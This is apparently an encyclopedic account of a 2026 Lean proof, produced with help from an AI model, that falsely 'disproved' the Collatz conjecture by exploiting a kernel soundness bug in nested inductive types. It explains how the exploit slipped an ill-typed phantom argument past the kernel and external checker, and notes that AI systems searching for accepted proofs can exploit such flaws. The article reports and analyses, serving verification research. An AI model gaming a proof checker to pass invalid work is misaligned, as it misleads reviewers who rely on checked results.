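# The false Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture (2026) and the kernel bug behind it

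## The Collatz conjecture and how Lean checks a proof

On 25 July 2026, the computer scientist Ramana Kumar published a proof, produced with help from an AI model, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which people write mathematics so that a computer can check it, accepted the proof, but the proof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traced the mistaken acceptance to a bug in Lean's kernel, the small part of the system that decides whether a proof passes.

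### The conjecture

Take a positive integer. If it is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one. Then do the same to the result, and go on. The mathematician Lothar Collatz introduced the problem in 1937, and the conjecture is that every starting number sooner or later arrives at 1. From 6 the sequence runs

6 → 3 → 10 → 5 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

which takes eight steps. (From 1 the rule leads to 4, then 2, then 1 again, so a sequence that has reached 1 goes round that loop for ever.) Other small numbers take much longer. The sequence from 27 needs 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 on the way.

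Write T(n) for the result of one step and Tᵏ(n) for the result of k steps. The conjecture and its negation are then:

- Conjecture: for every n ≥ 1 there is a k with Tᵏ(n) = 1.
- Negation: there is an n ≥ 1 such that Tᵏ(n) ≠ 1 for every k.

A disproof therefore has to show that at least one positive integer has a sequence that never reaches 1. Such a sequence must either enter a loop that does not contain 1 or grow without bound. A bounded sequence has only finitely many possible values, so it must eventually repeat one, and from then on it cycles.

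A disproof of the conjecture can show that some number never reaches 1 without identifying that number. In classical logic, one can assume that every n reaches 1, derive a contradiction, and conclude that some n does not. Naming the number would not always make the disproof easy to check. If the number led into a second loop, anyone could confirm this by running the sequence until it repeated, but no finite run could show that a sequence grows forever, so the reader would still need a proof in that case. A claimed disproof is therefore not suspect merely because it gives no number.

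Most mathematicians who have studied the conjecture expect it to be true. An odd step roughly triples the number, and the resulting even number can be halved twice on average, so each odd number in a sequence should be about three quarters of the previous odd number on average. This suggests that sequences shrink in the long run. But the argument treats the pattern of odd and even numbers as random, and it does not rule out a second loop.

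Computer searches have found no counterexample to the Collatz conjecture. David Barina's *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem* reports that by 7 November 2026 his project had verified the conjecture for every number below 2075 × 2⁶⁰ (about 2⁷¹·⁰², or 2.4 × 10²¹), so any counterexample must be at least that large. *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture* (2025) had already reported a bound of 2⁷¹. The project checks numbers in blocks of 2⁴⁰, about a trillion, and a modern graphics processor takes about five seconds per block.

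As of December 2026 the conjecture is still open. Andreas-Stephan Elsenhans writes in a note on testing very large single numbers that it has "resisted all attempts at a general proof". ProofAtlas, a site where AI agents work on mathematical problems, also lists it as open and includes a partial result in a September 2026 paper by Lech Mazur. The paper proves, with a Lean-checked formalization, that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps.

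A refutation in July 2026 was surprising but not absurd. Lawrence Paulson pointed out in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that language models had lately become quite good at finding counterexamples to conjectures, "so why not Collatz?" The way Lean checks proofs gave people some reason to take a Lean-checked disproof seriously.

### From source text to verdict

In Lean's logic, a proposition is a type, and a proof of it is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that the object has the type its author gave it. This is in principle the same check a compiler makes when it rejects text where a program needs a number.

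One way to write the Collatz conjecture in Lean is this:

```
def step (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

def Collatz : Prop :=
  ∀ n, 0 < n → ∃ k, Nat.repeat step k n = 1
```

Here `Nat` is the type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), `Prop` is the type of propositions, and `Nat.repeat step k n` applies `step` to `n` k times. These lines only define the proposition. To prove or refute it, a user writes a `theorem` with `Collatz` or `¬ Collatz` as its statement, followed by a proof.

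The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* chapter sets out what happens next. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and Lean expands any shorthand notation. Then the elaborator takes over, the part of Lean that turns what the user wrote into fully explicit terms. People leave a great deal out when they write mathematics. In

```
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
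```

nobody has specified that the numerals are natural numbers or which of Lean's many additions the plus sign denotes. The elaborator works these things out and writes them in. It also runs tactics, which are small programs that search for a proof or for a piece of one. And it translates away conveniences that the core language lacks: a recursive function, for instance, becomes an application of a recursor, a primitive that comes with each data type and that cannot run for ever.

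The output is a proof term, the complete proof as a data object. The kernel works out which proposition this term proves and compares it with the theorem's statement, computing where it needs to. In the example, `rfl` proves equations whose two sides are the same, so the kernel evaluates `2 + 2`, gets 4, and accepts the proof. Lean then adds the theorem to its environment, the record of everything it has accepted, and later proofs can use the theorem.

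Users can define new data types, called inductive types, by listing their constructors, such as zero and successor for the natural numbers. The kernel checks each of these types because a badly formed one can make the logic unsound, just as a bad proof can. It also generates the type's recursor. The July bug was in the kernel's code for nested inductive types, which occur inside another type in their own definition.

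Lean's developers wrote the kernel in C++ and kept it deliberately small. The guide *Type Checking in Lean 4* connects this to the "de Bruijn criterion", which allows a proof assistant to use procedures of any complexity to find a proof, provided that it ends up with a term in a simple language that a small program can check. If a mistake in a tactic produces a bad term, the kernel rejects it, so the user loses some time but no false theorem is accepted. This makes Lean attractive for proofs by AI models, because nobody needs to trust the model or know how it found the proof.

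### Axioms and `sorry`

The kernel always checks a proof relative to axioms. An axiom in Lean is a constant that someone declares to have a certain type, without proof, and the kernel allows any proposition as that type.

The best-known way to abuse this is `sorry`, a placeholder for an unwritten proof. The elaborator turns it into an appeal to an axiom named `sorryAx`, which yields a proof of whatever the context requires. Lean accepts the file with a warning, which can be easy to miss. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* chapter, the blue double check marks that an editor shows beside a finished theorem appear even if a lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. If `sorryAx` is on the list, the proof is incomplete. A name containing `_native` means that the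 proof relies on the result of running compiled code.

Three axioms may appear there without cause for concern, and most ordinary mathematics in Lean uses them. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* chapter gives their exact form:

- `propext : (a ↔ b) → a = b`. Two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound : r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b`. If a relation r holds between a and b, they become equal once one divides the type by r. With "leaves the same remainder on division by 7" as the relation, 4 and 11 become the same element.
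- `Classical.choice : Nonempty α → α`. From the bare fact that a type has a member, one obtains a member.

The *Axioms and Computation* chapter of *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* explains how to derive the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is either true or false, from these three axioms. This law allows a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that doesn't identify a specific counterexample.

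De Moura describes Kumar's proof as free of `sorry`. That rules out the simplest explanation for a false theorem in Lean, which is that somebody left a gap in the proof and did not mention it.

### Metaprogramming and export

Most of Lean, including the elaborator and the tactics, is written in Lean, and users can extend it. Metaprogramming means writing Lean code that builds terms and declarations while Lean processes a file. Every tactic is a metaprogram. Most metaprograms use the elaborator's functions, which check types along the way, but they don't have to. A metaprogram can build a declaration that the elaborator would reject and send it directly to the kernel. According to de Moura, the bug behind the Collatz proof can be reached only this way, because the elaborator would otherwise catch the bad term.

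This freedom is deliberate, and in a correct system it doesn't harm soundness, because the kernel has to reject ill-typed declarations wherever they come from. But it means the elaborator can't be relied on as a second safeguard. Metaprograms can also use low-level functions to add a theorem to the environment without having the kernel check it, and they can run arbitrary code on the user's computer. The Lean Language Reference therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, presumably because a system searching for anything Lean will accept can find a flaw without anyone having intended it.

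Proofs of this sort can also be checked outside Lean. A program called `lean4export` writes the declarations, in the kernel's own language, to a plain data file. An external checker, a separately written program that implements the same logic, reads the file and checks everything from the start. It doesn't run tactics or metaprograms, because the file contains only their output. *Type Checking in Lean 4* compares using several checkers to a Venn diagram with one circle per program, in which the user has to trust only that the region where all the circles overlap contains no soundness bug. A week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, also accepted Kumar's proof.

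### Why a proof of `False` proves everything

Lean has a proposition called `False`, which is meant to have no proof. It is an inductive type with an empty list of constructors. To argue from a hypothesis in Lean, one deals with each way in which the hypothesis could have come about. For `False` there are no ways, so there is nothing to deal with, and any conclusion whatever follows. The name of this step is `False.elim`. Given a proof `h` of `False`, one line each is enough for the Collatz conjecture and for its negation:

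```
theorem collatz_true  (h : False) : Collatz   := h.elim
theorem collatz_false (h : False) : ¬ Collatz := h.elim
```

The two proofs are the same, and neither uses anything about halving or tripling. The manual's example proves `2 = 5` this way.

A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of `False`, from which every other theorem follows. According to the release note for the repaired version, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) in the Lean Language Reference, a malicious metaprogram could get the kernel to accept "a proof of False, or any other theorem". Kumar's result was startling because the conjecture is famous, but the same bug could just as well have been used to "prove" the conjecture true.

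`#print axioms` would not have revealed the trick either. The command lists the axioms a proof uses, but this exploit relied on a data type that the kernel should have rejected. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for Lean checkers, includes a version of the exploit, *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which builds an "axiom-free proof of False".

### Three ways a checked proof can fail

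When Lean accepts something that is false or seems false, the fault may lie in the statement, the logic or the program, and each kind of fault needs a very different fix.

A wrong statement is the most ordinary of these, and Collatz offers a neat case. Suppose someone writes the negation but forgets to require that n be positive:

```
theorem not_a_disproof : ∃ n, ∀ k, Nat.repeat step k n ≠ 1
```

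This is true, and it takes a few lines to prove. If n is 0, then n is even and half of it is 0, so the sequence stays at 0 forever. The kernel and every other checker would be right to accept the theorem, but it has no bearing on a conjecture about positive integers. Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one its author had in mind. Someone has to check that by reading the statement and the definitions it depends on, and an adversary can make this hard. *Type Checking in Lean 4* mentions two methods: redefining something deep in the dependencies, where a referee will not look, and using Unicode characters that resemble familiar ones.

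An inconsistent logic is a deeper problem, because the rules themselves permit a proof of `False` and a checker that follows them correctly will accept it. Lean's manual shows that adding one axiom can cause this, even an axiom that looks reasonable to many programmers. Under this axiom, if a function f works on lists of every type, applying g to each element and then f to the list gives the same result as applying f first and then g. But with excluded middle, one can define an f that returns the empty list when the elements are natural numbers and leaves every other list unchanged. If g sends the element of a one-element list of some other type to 42, applying g first gives [42], which f turns into the empty list. Applying f first leaves the list unchanged, and g then gives [42]. The axiom therefore makes the empty list equal to [42], which proves `False`.

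In that example, `#print axioms` would expose the added axiom. A flaw in Lean's built-in rules would leave no such trace, and a second checker for the same rules would not catch it. Confidence in the rules therefore rests on mathematical argument. Ho (2024) asked on Lean's discussion forum, in *Consistency of choice + fun ext + prop ext axioms*, what one could cite for the safety of the standard axioms, and was pointed to Mario Carneiro's master's thesis on Lean's type theory. The thesis shows that Lean's theory is consistent if set theory with certain additional axioms about very large infinite sets is consistent.

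That leaves a faulty implementation of a sound logic, in which the program accepts a step that the rules forbid. Independent checkers help because two people who implement the same rules separately will rarely make the same mistake. One can also try to prove the program correct. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented a checker written in Lean itself, so that theorems about the checker can be stated and proved in Lean. It ran 20 to 50 percent slower than the C++ kernel and could check all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The proof of its correctness is unfinished. According to de Moura, the proof did not yet cover inductive types as of August 2026, and the checker had the same bug as the official kernel.

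De Moura puts the July bug in this last group, calling it "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The details support him, since Lean's rules require every argument of a type to be well typed, and nanoda, which follows the same rules, inspected the argument that the official kernel skipped.

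## The claimed disproof, from 25 July to 1 August 2026

Kumar's disproof appeared less than a week after an AI model had helped refute another famous conjecture. On 19–20 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebraic geometry. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026), Alpöge found the counterexample with Anthropic's language model Fable 5 and broke the news in a casual post on X. The counterexample held up when others checked it.

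The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map has a polynomial inverse, which sends (x, y) back to (x − y², y). Every polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a Jacobian determinant that is the same non-zero number everywhere, which is 1 in this example. The determinant comes from the map's partial derivatives and measures how much the map stretches space near a point. Ott-Heinrich Keller asked in 1939 whether the converse is true, so that a constant, non-zero determinant guarantees a polynomial inverse. A counterexample over the complex numbers must have such a determinant but send two different points to the same place. Anyone with a computer algebra program can check one by computing the determinant and evaluating the map at the two points.

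Mathematicians could therefore test Alpöge's counterexample without trusting any proof assistant. A disproof of Collatz need not contain a number that anyone can test, and the case for Kumar's result rested on Lean. But the Jacobian counterexample made Kumar's claim harder to dismiss. An AI model had just overturned a conjecture that people had worked on for decades, and the Collatz disproof was a second claim of this kind, made a few days later with a formal proof attached.

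There was also reason for doubt, because on 22 July Lean's developers had released a fix for a different soundness bug in the kernel. Patrick Hulin had found that bug with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. The release note, *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), played down the danger, explaining that the bug worked only if a malicious metaprogram ran in the same process as the kernel, and that such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. The note added that the bug did not affect comparator, Lean's tool for untrusted proofs. Comparator tests whether a submission proves exactly the stated theorem with only permitted axioms, and it has the proof checked in a separate process. By 25 July AI models had recently helped to refute a famous conjecture and to find a bug in Lean's kernel, so a Lean-checked disproof of Collatz could have been either a real result or the product of another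 kernel bug.

### The repository and its author

Kumar published the proof on Saturday 25 July in a public code repository, CollatzLean, under the username xrchz. Its main theorem was that some positive integer never reaches 1, which is the negation of the Collatz conjecture.

The proof passed the checks that a careful reader would try first. It contained no `sorry` and needed no added axiom, and Lean's kernel accepted it. A version of nanoda, the external checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted it, but only because that version had a separate bug.

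Nanoda's acceptance of the disproof was weaker evidence than it looked, because the version used was a week old. De Moura says nanoda's bug was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, which would be about 21 July. If so, the fixed version already existed when Kumar's repository appeared, and anyone who downloaded the newest version that weekend would probably have seen it reject the proof. But readers who heard only that nanoda had accepted the disproof had no reason to ask which version had been used.

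Kumar had worked for years on how far one can trust a program that checks proofs. In 2016, when he was a PhD student at Cambridge, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, listed him among its grant recipients. The institute's profile of him, *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (Revathi Kumar, 2016), gives the recommended amount as $36,750 and the project as "Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning". The project started from the idea of an AI system that improves itself. Such a system should change itself only if it knows the change is an improvement, so it needs some way to trust what the changed version will do.

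Kumar later helped to build a proof assistant whose own correctness has a formal proof. *Candle* (2022), by Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues, presented a verified implementation of HOL Light, an older proof assistant known for its very small kernel. Kumar was one of the paper's four authors and was affiliated with DeepMind. Candle looks much like HOL Light to its user, but it runs on CakeML, a compiler that also has a correctness proof, and the team verified it in a third system, HOL4. Such work aims to rule out programming mistakes in the checker, like the one behind the Collatz disproof.

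### From a disproof of Collatz to a proof of `False`

On Tuesday 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a small proof of `False` and opened issue #14576 in Lean's public bug tracker.

While the theorem was about Collatz, a reader could still think the proof might contain new mathematics. Reducing it to a proof of `False` ruled that out. The reduction also made the work of Lean's developers much easier, because they could study the short piece of code that the kernel wrongly accepted and didn't first have to understand a supposed argument about halving and tripling.

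De Moura and his colleagues pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reviewed it and suggested improvements, the developers merged it, and Lean 4.32.2 came out the same day. Kumar's repository, which contained a working method for getting Lean to accept any theorem, had been public for three days before Gopinathan's report. People who find a security flaw usually tell the software's maintainers privately and give them time to fix it before publishing an exploit.

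The release note in the Lean Language Reference credits Kumar with discovering the issue and Gopinathan with reporting it. It expresses more concern than the note from six days earlier. Hulin's bug did not affect comparator, but a proof exploiting the new bug could pass comparator's check. Comparator runs the check in a separate process to protect the kernel from interference, which does not help when the kernel itself accepts a bad declaration. The developers also urged anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean, because Kumar had shown that a single proof could exploit unrelated bugs in both.

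*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong by two specialists in formal methods, Max and Thomas, offers some evidence of how hard it would have been to spot the trick without Gopinathan's reduction. Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, says that when the malformed data type from the Collatz exploit is written as ordinary Lean source, the elaborator reports an error before the declaration reaches the kernel. He says that something also goes wrong when one inspects the type in the panel that Lean's editor provides for this purpose. Max goes further, writing that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Anthropic's model Claude, could discover the cheating.

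Max's remark should be read with care because it is short, was made after the event, and leaves out who reviewed the proof, when they did so, and whether they already suspected a trick. Thomas's tests are more concrete, but they work best for someone who has already picked out the suspicious data type. Noticing that a proof does something odd is also much easier than finding the exact check that the kernel omits. Some readers may have seen through the proof quickly without working out which part of Lean was at fault, so the three days between the repository and the issue do not show that it fooled experts for that long.

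The distinction matters for a $256 bet that Max and Thomas made in the same post. Max bets that, within a year, someone will publish an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result that passes comparator and whose flaw goes undiscovered for at least 48 hours, even though two or more experienced Lean programmers are discussing it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum. Thomas bets that this won't happen. Max considers the Collatz proof relevant to the bet but not an example of what he predicts, because reviewers could tell that it was flawed. Thomas expects more soundness bugs and expects AI models to exploit them, but he thinks a community with so many ways of inspecting a proof will catch the bad ones in time.

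### First reactions

The news spread on Zulip, X, LinkedIn and Mastodon. Paulson, the Cambridge computer scientist who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote a blog post about it on 30 July, two days after the repair. He opened with a mock announcement ("Sensational news!") that Kumar had refuted the Collatz conjecture and that two checkers had accepted the proof, then told readers that the proof was wrong.

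Paulson said he was not writing to gloat and pointed out that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He mainly objected to the design of systems like Lean, which he thinks put too much into the kernel. He attributed the bug to nested inductive types only as a rumour and wrote that nanoda had "somehow" missed the error, although the release note of 28 July had already covered both points.

Other people proposed that Lean remove or restrict metaprogramming, since the exploit depended on it. De Moura called this misguided because the kernel is responsible for ensuring soundness.

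De Moura published his postmortem on 1 August, a week after Kumar's repository appeared, with revisions suggested by Breitner and Sebastian Ullrich. He is Lean's chief architect and a co-founder of the Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops it, so this was close to an official account. He described the two bugs separately and explained how one proof had come to exploit both. De Moura also reported that Kumar thought it a coincidence that the disproof had appeared so soon after the report of the nanoda bug, but could not exclude that the AI model had seen that report.

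### What Kumar meant by it

Kumar is not on record as saying whether he offered the disproof as a real result, a test of Lean or a provocation. De Moura's postmortem does not discuss Kumar's motives. It puts "disproof" in quotation marks, but by then the proof was known to be invalid.

The most direct evidence is second-hand. In the comment about reviewers, Max also writes that Kumar found the bug and used it "cheekily" in the rollout of his company, which uses Candle. On this account, the disproof was a publicity stunt that also made a serious point. A company built on a verified proof assistant has an interest in showing that an unverified one can accept an invalid proof, and a false result about a famous conjecture attracts far more attention than a bug report.

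This fits what else is known about Kumar. Someone who had helped to verify a proof assistant would have been unusually well placed to suspect the kernel when Lean accepted a refutation of Collatz. The choice of theorem fits too, since the exploit would have worked equally well on an obscure statement that nobody would have noticed. If the aim was publicity for verified checkers, it partly succeeded. In his post of 30 July, Paulson advised readers who care most about soundness to use HOL Light or HOL4, and in a footnote he named Candle as "the ultimate" choice. He did not mention that Kumar was one of Candle's authors.

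The construction of the proof is weak evidence that Kumar intended a demonstration, because an AI model helped to produce it. According to de Moura, the expression that Lean's kernel failed to inspect was one that the old nanoda would accept, which is hard to explain as an accident. But the model could have found that expression while searching for something that both checkers would accept, and Kumar's uncertainty about what the model had seen suggests that he did not plan every part of the exploit himself. The credit in the release note is also ambiguous. Kumar may have "discovered" the bug by recognising it before he published, or only in the sense that it first came to light in his repository.

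A deliberate demonstration is still the most likely explanation, mainly because of Max's comment and Kumar's background. But Kumar may at first have mistaken the model's output for a real proof, or published it without being sure what was wrong with it.

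## The missing check in Lean's kernel

The central data type in Kumar's proof was a nested inductive type containing an expression that broke Lean's typing rules, and the kernel never checked that expression. Understanding why requires some knowledge of how Lean handles simpler types.

### Constructors and recursors

The constructors of an inductive type are the ways of making a value of that type. The natural numbers have two:

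```
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ : Nat → Nat
```

A natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number, so 3 is `succ (succ (succ zero))`. From the constructors Lean derives the recursor, the rule for computing with the type and for proving things about it by cases. To define a function F on the natural numbers, one supplies a starting value a and a step s, and the recursor produces a function with

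```
F zero     = a
F (succ n) = s n (F n)
```

If a is 0 and the step s adds 2 to the previous result, F doubles its input. Proof by induction uses the same recursor. Here a is a proof that some statement holds for zero, s turns a proof for n into a proof for n + 1, and F takes any number and returns a proof for it. The recursor also takes an argument called the motive, which specifies the type of value it should return or the statement it should prove for each number.

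According to Lean's *Inductive Types*, a chapter of the reference manual, a new inductive type extends the core logic itself, and Lean does not encode it in terms of anything more basic. Once the kernel has accepted the type, it uses the recursor's equations as rules of computation and asks for no proof of them. That is how a bad definition can make the whole logic inconsistent. The chapter gives this example:

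```
inductive Bad where
  | bad : (Bad → Bad) → Bad
```

Making a value of `Bad` requires a function that takes values of `Bad` as input. The kernel rejects the definition because it would permit a circular argument that ends in a proof of `False`. *The Secret Life of Inductive Types*, a guide to Lean's kernel, lists the other conditions on a constructor, including that it must produce a value of the type being defined and that the declared type of each field must actually be a type. The data type in the Collatz proof broke this last condition.

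### Parameters, indices and phantom parameters

Many types take arguments. `List α` is the type of lists whose elements have type α, and Lean distinguishes two kinds of argument, parameters and indices. A parameter stays the same throughout the definition, while an index can change from one occurrence of the type to the next. The manual's example has one of each:

```
inductive EvenOddList (α : Type) : Bool → Type where
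  | nil  : EvenOddList α true
  | cons : α → EvenOddList α b → EvenOddList α (not b)
```

This is a list that also records whether its length is even. The element type α is a parameter because it stays the same throughout, while the true-or-false value is an index because each added element flips it.

The recursor fixes the parameters once, at the start, and everything after that refers to the same α. Its motive, however, has to cover every value of the index, because a recursion that begins with an even list passes through an odd one at the next step. If a supposed parameter could change along the way, the recursor would apply a statement about one type to values of another.

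A phantom parameter is one that none of the constructors' fields mentions. Here is a container with such a parameter:

```
inductive Labelled (α : Type) (n : Nat) where
  | wrap : α → Labelled α n
```

The only field of `wrap` has type α, so the number n appears nowhere in the data. The type checker still treats `Labelled String 7` and `Labelled String 8` as different types. Programmers use phantom parameters like n to distinguish values that look alike, such as lengths in metres and lengths in feet.

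### How the kernel handles a tree of lists

The standard example of a nested inductive type is a tree whose node holds a list of trees, so that `Tree` occurs inside `List` in its own definition:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

A leaf is a node with an empty list. Computing something about a tree, such as its number of nodes, requires the results for its children. The children are stored in a list, so the recursion must go through the list to reach them.

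One can get round this by defining trees and lists of trees together, as a pair of mutual inductive types, which are types whose definitions refer to each other:

```
mutual
inductive ListTree where
  | nil : ListTree
  | cons (first : Tree) (rest : ListTree) : ListTree
inductive Tree where
  | node (children : ListTree) : Tree
end
```

`ListTree` is a copy of `List` that can hold only trees, and it makes counting nodes easy. A tree's count is one plus the total for its list. An empty list has total zero, and any other list has the count of its first tree plus the total for the rest. But a user who wrote `List Tree` wants ordinary lists, and the functions and theorems in Lean's library for ordinary lists don't apply to `ListTree`.

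Lean gives such users the recursor they need and lets them keep their lists. For `Tree`, the kernel makes a copy of `List Tree`, uses it, and then removes it. Breitner (2024) worked this out on Lean's discussion forum, in *nested inductives in the kernel*. He had assumed that the elaborator rewrote nested types as mutual ones, so that the kernel handled only the mutual version. Then he noticed that the finished recursor for `Tree` mentioned `List Tree` and no copy of it, and he found the explanation in the kernel's source code.

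Lean 3, the previous version, did this work outside the kernel by simulating nested and mutual types with simpler ones. Carneiro reports that the simulation was inefficient and could not handle every legitimate definition, so Lean 4 moved the work into the kernel, making it part of the code that everyone has to trust.

Carneiro had explained the procedure in *Complicated induction*, a forum thread started by Gadgil (2023). The kernel first searches the definition for containers that have the new type among their parameters. In the tree it finds `List Tree`. It then searches the container's constructors, with `Tree` filled in, for more containers, and continues until it finds no new ones. (A tree with an array of children would lead it to lists as well, because Lean defines arrays in terms of lists.) The kernel turns each container it has found into a temporary auxiliary type like `ListTree`.

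Next, the kernel checks the whole group as ordinary mutual types and generates their recursors. Finally, it translates the results back by replacing the auxiliary type `ListTree` with `List Tree` throughout, and adds them to the environment. The resulting recursor has two motives, one for trees and one for lists of trees.

Users occasionally see one of these temporary types in an error message. *argument has type _nested* (Baskakov, 2024) describes an error Baskakov got while defining a small programming language with records. The message gave an argument's type as `_nested.List_1`, the kernel's temporary copy of a list type, although nothing in Baskakov's code had that name.

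### How an argument escapes the check

A comment in the kernel's source code, which Breitner quotes, gives the exact replacement:

```
I Ds is   becomes   Iaux As is
```

Here `I` is the container, `Ds` are its parameters, and `is` are its indices. `Iaux` is the auxiliary type, and `As` are the parameters of the type the user is defining. The kernel keeps the container's indices in place but removes its parameters from this expression and substitutes them into the constructors of the auxiliary type.

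This causes no problem for `List Tree`, because the parameter `Tree` disappears from `List Tree` but reappears in the auxiliary type's `cons` constructor as the type of the first element, where the kernel checks it.

A container with a phantom parameter behaves differently. This type nests itself inside `Labelled`:

```
inductive Chain where
  | stop : Chain
  | next : Labelled Chain 7 → Chain
```

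The container's parameters are `Chain` and 7. The kernel substitutes both into the constructor `wrap`, whose only field has type α, so `Chain` appears in the copy and 7 does not:

```
mutual
inductive Chain where
  | stop : Chain
  | next : LabelledChain → Chain
inductive LabelledChain where
  | wrap : Chain → LabelledChain
end
```

This is harmless as long as the missing argument is a number. If the text "hello" replaces the 7, the expression `Labelled Chain "hello"` breaks the typing rules, because `Labelled` takes a natural number as its second argument. But the temporary group is the same as before, with no text in it, and it passes every check.

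While it checks the group, the kernel keeps a list of which container each auxiliary type stands for. Here the list pairs `LabelledChain` with `Labelled Chain "hello"`. When the kernel translates back, it copies the expression from this list into the type of `next`. The environment then contains a constructor with an ill-typed argument that the kernel never checked.

The data type in the Collatz exploit had the same shape. Lean's Kernel Arena test for the exploit describes a type E with a parameter w and a constructor containing `L (E w) b`. The ill-typed expression b is the argument for the phantom parameter of the container L. By the rule in the source comment, the kernel would have replaced all of `L (E w) b` with an auxiliary type applied to w alone.

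If n had been an index of `Labelled`, the trick would have failed. The replacement keeps indices, so the kernel would have checked the auxiliary type applied to "hello" and rejected the mismatch.

In July 2024, two years before the Collatz proof, Breitner (2024) suggested in *kernel extension* moving much of the work on nested types out of the kernel. Arthur Adjedj, who had been experimenting with the same code, wanted to extend the translation inside the kernel and thought this would add little risk. He argued that the important checks all came after the translation into mutual types, so they would catch any ill-formed type it produced. His argument did not cover the reverse case, in which the translation turns an ill-formed definition into a well-formed one. This happened with a phantom parameter. The checks approved the translated definition, and the kernel then restored the ill-formed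 original.

Breitner was less comfortable. In October 2024 he wrote in the same thread that if he had to bet on where someone would find a soundness bug, the handling of mutual inductive types "would be high on my list". He meant a programming oversight, not a fundamental flaw. Adjedj agreed and pointed out that the kernel never type-checked the recursors it generated.

Checking the finished recursor would probably have stopped the Collatz exploit. The recursor for `Chain` needs a motive for the nested container, and that motive's type contains `Labelled Chain "hello"` in full after the translation back. Breitner replied in 2024 that such a check would do no harm and should add little overhead. Lean's developers added one in August 2026.

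### From an ill-typed expression to `False`

Even a misplaced piece of text in a parameter that holds no data matters, because the kernel checks a definition only once, before adding it to the environment, and relies on it afterwards.

Carneiro explains the consequences in his paper on lean4lean, whose code closely follows the official kernel. The function that works out an expression's type has a fast mode that skips checking the expression's parts. The result in this mode is guaranteed to be correct only if the expression was already well typed. The function that simplifies expressions has a similar condition. If an ill-typed expression gets into the environment, these guarantees no longer apply to it, and the kernel can assign it a type it does not have.

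To see how this can produce a proof of `False`, imagine a structure called `Certificate` with a single field, which holds a proof of some statement P. Nobody can make a `Certificate` without first proving P, so anyone who has one can safely read the proof out of it. If P is `False`, no certificates exist. Now suppose somebody gets the kernel to treat the number 7 as a `Certificate`. Reading the field of 7 gives an expression to which the kernel assigns the type `False`. The number 7 contains no proof, but the kernel accepts an expression as a proof if it has the right type, and it takes the type of a field from the definition of the structure.

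The Collatz exploit used a confusion of this kind. Its hidden argument applied a projection, the operation that reads a field from a structure, to a value of an unrelated structure. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, classifies the result as "type confusion" in its advisory *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*. Type confusion is a familiar category of security flaw in which a program handles data of one type as if it had another. The exploit also padded two expressions until their hashes, short fingerprints that the kernel uses to look up earlier results, matched. VulnCheck describes the padding as a way around the kernel's caching, not as the cause of the bug.

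The advisory attributes the bug to the projection, saying that the kernel failed to compare the structure named in a projection with the type of the value. Lean's developers, however, describe the projection in their test as "merely the payload" and say that what matters is whether a checker examines the phantom argument. They fixed the bug by making the kernel check that argument, which supports their view.

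### Why the elaborator did not help

Writing the `Chain` example in an ordinary Lean file could not have triggered the bug. The elaborator would report an error at `Labelled Chain "hello"`, because `"hello"` is text and a number is required there, so the kernel would never receive the definition.

This also helps explain why the bug went unnoticed. The definitions in Lean's mathematical library come from source files that have passed through the elaborator, so rechecking the library, however often, would not have exposed the gap. Carneiro observed in 2024 that soundness bugs tend to be in poorly tested places because the developer never thought of the error. VulnCheck lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected, but this may only mean that nobody has established when the bug first appeared.

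A metaprogram can skip the elaborator's check by passing the definition straight to `addDecl`, the function that submits declarations to the kernel. According to VulnCheck, the exploit did this with the kernel's checking at its maximum. It did not turn off any check, alter a compiled file, or use the functions that add a declaration without checking it.

Exporting a proof and checking it again in a clean process exposes those cruder methods. This bug is one of those that The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) describes as surviving export, because the second run omits the same check. Lean's test for the bug is an exported file of about 1,100 lines that contains no metaprogram.

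The practical danger to most users was small. VulnCheck rates the bug's severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10, and notes that an attacker would have to get someone to run a metaprogram, for example by building a project or importing a malicious package. This requirement gives little protection to people who check proofs from strangers or AI models, since they normally do so by building someone else's project.

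### A mistake in the program or in the theory?

The `Chain` example supports de Moura's claim that this was an implementation bug. `Labelled` expects a type and a natural number, so Lean's theory rules out `Labelled Chain "hello"` regardless of its rules for nested types. Lean's developers could therefore fix the kernel without changing those rules or rejecting any valid definition.

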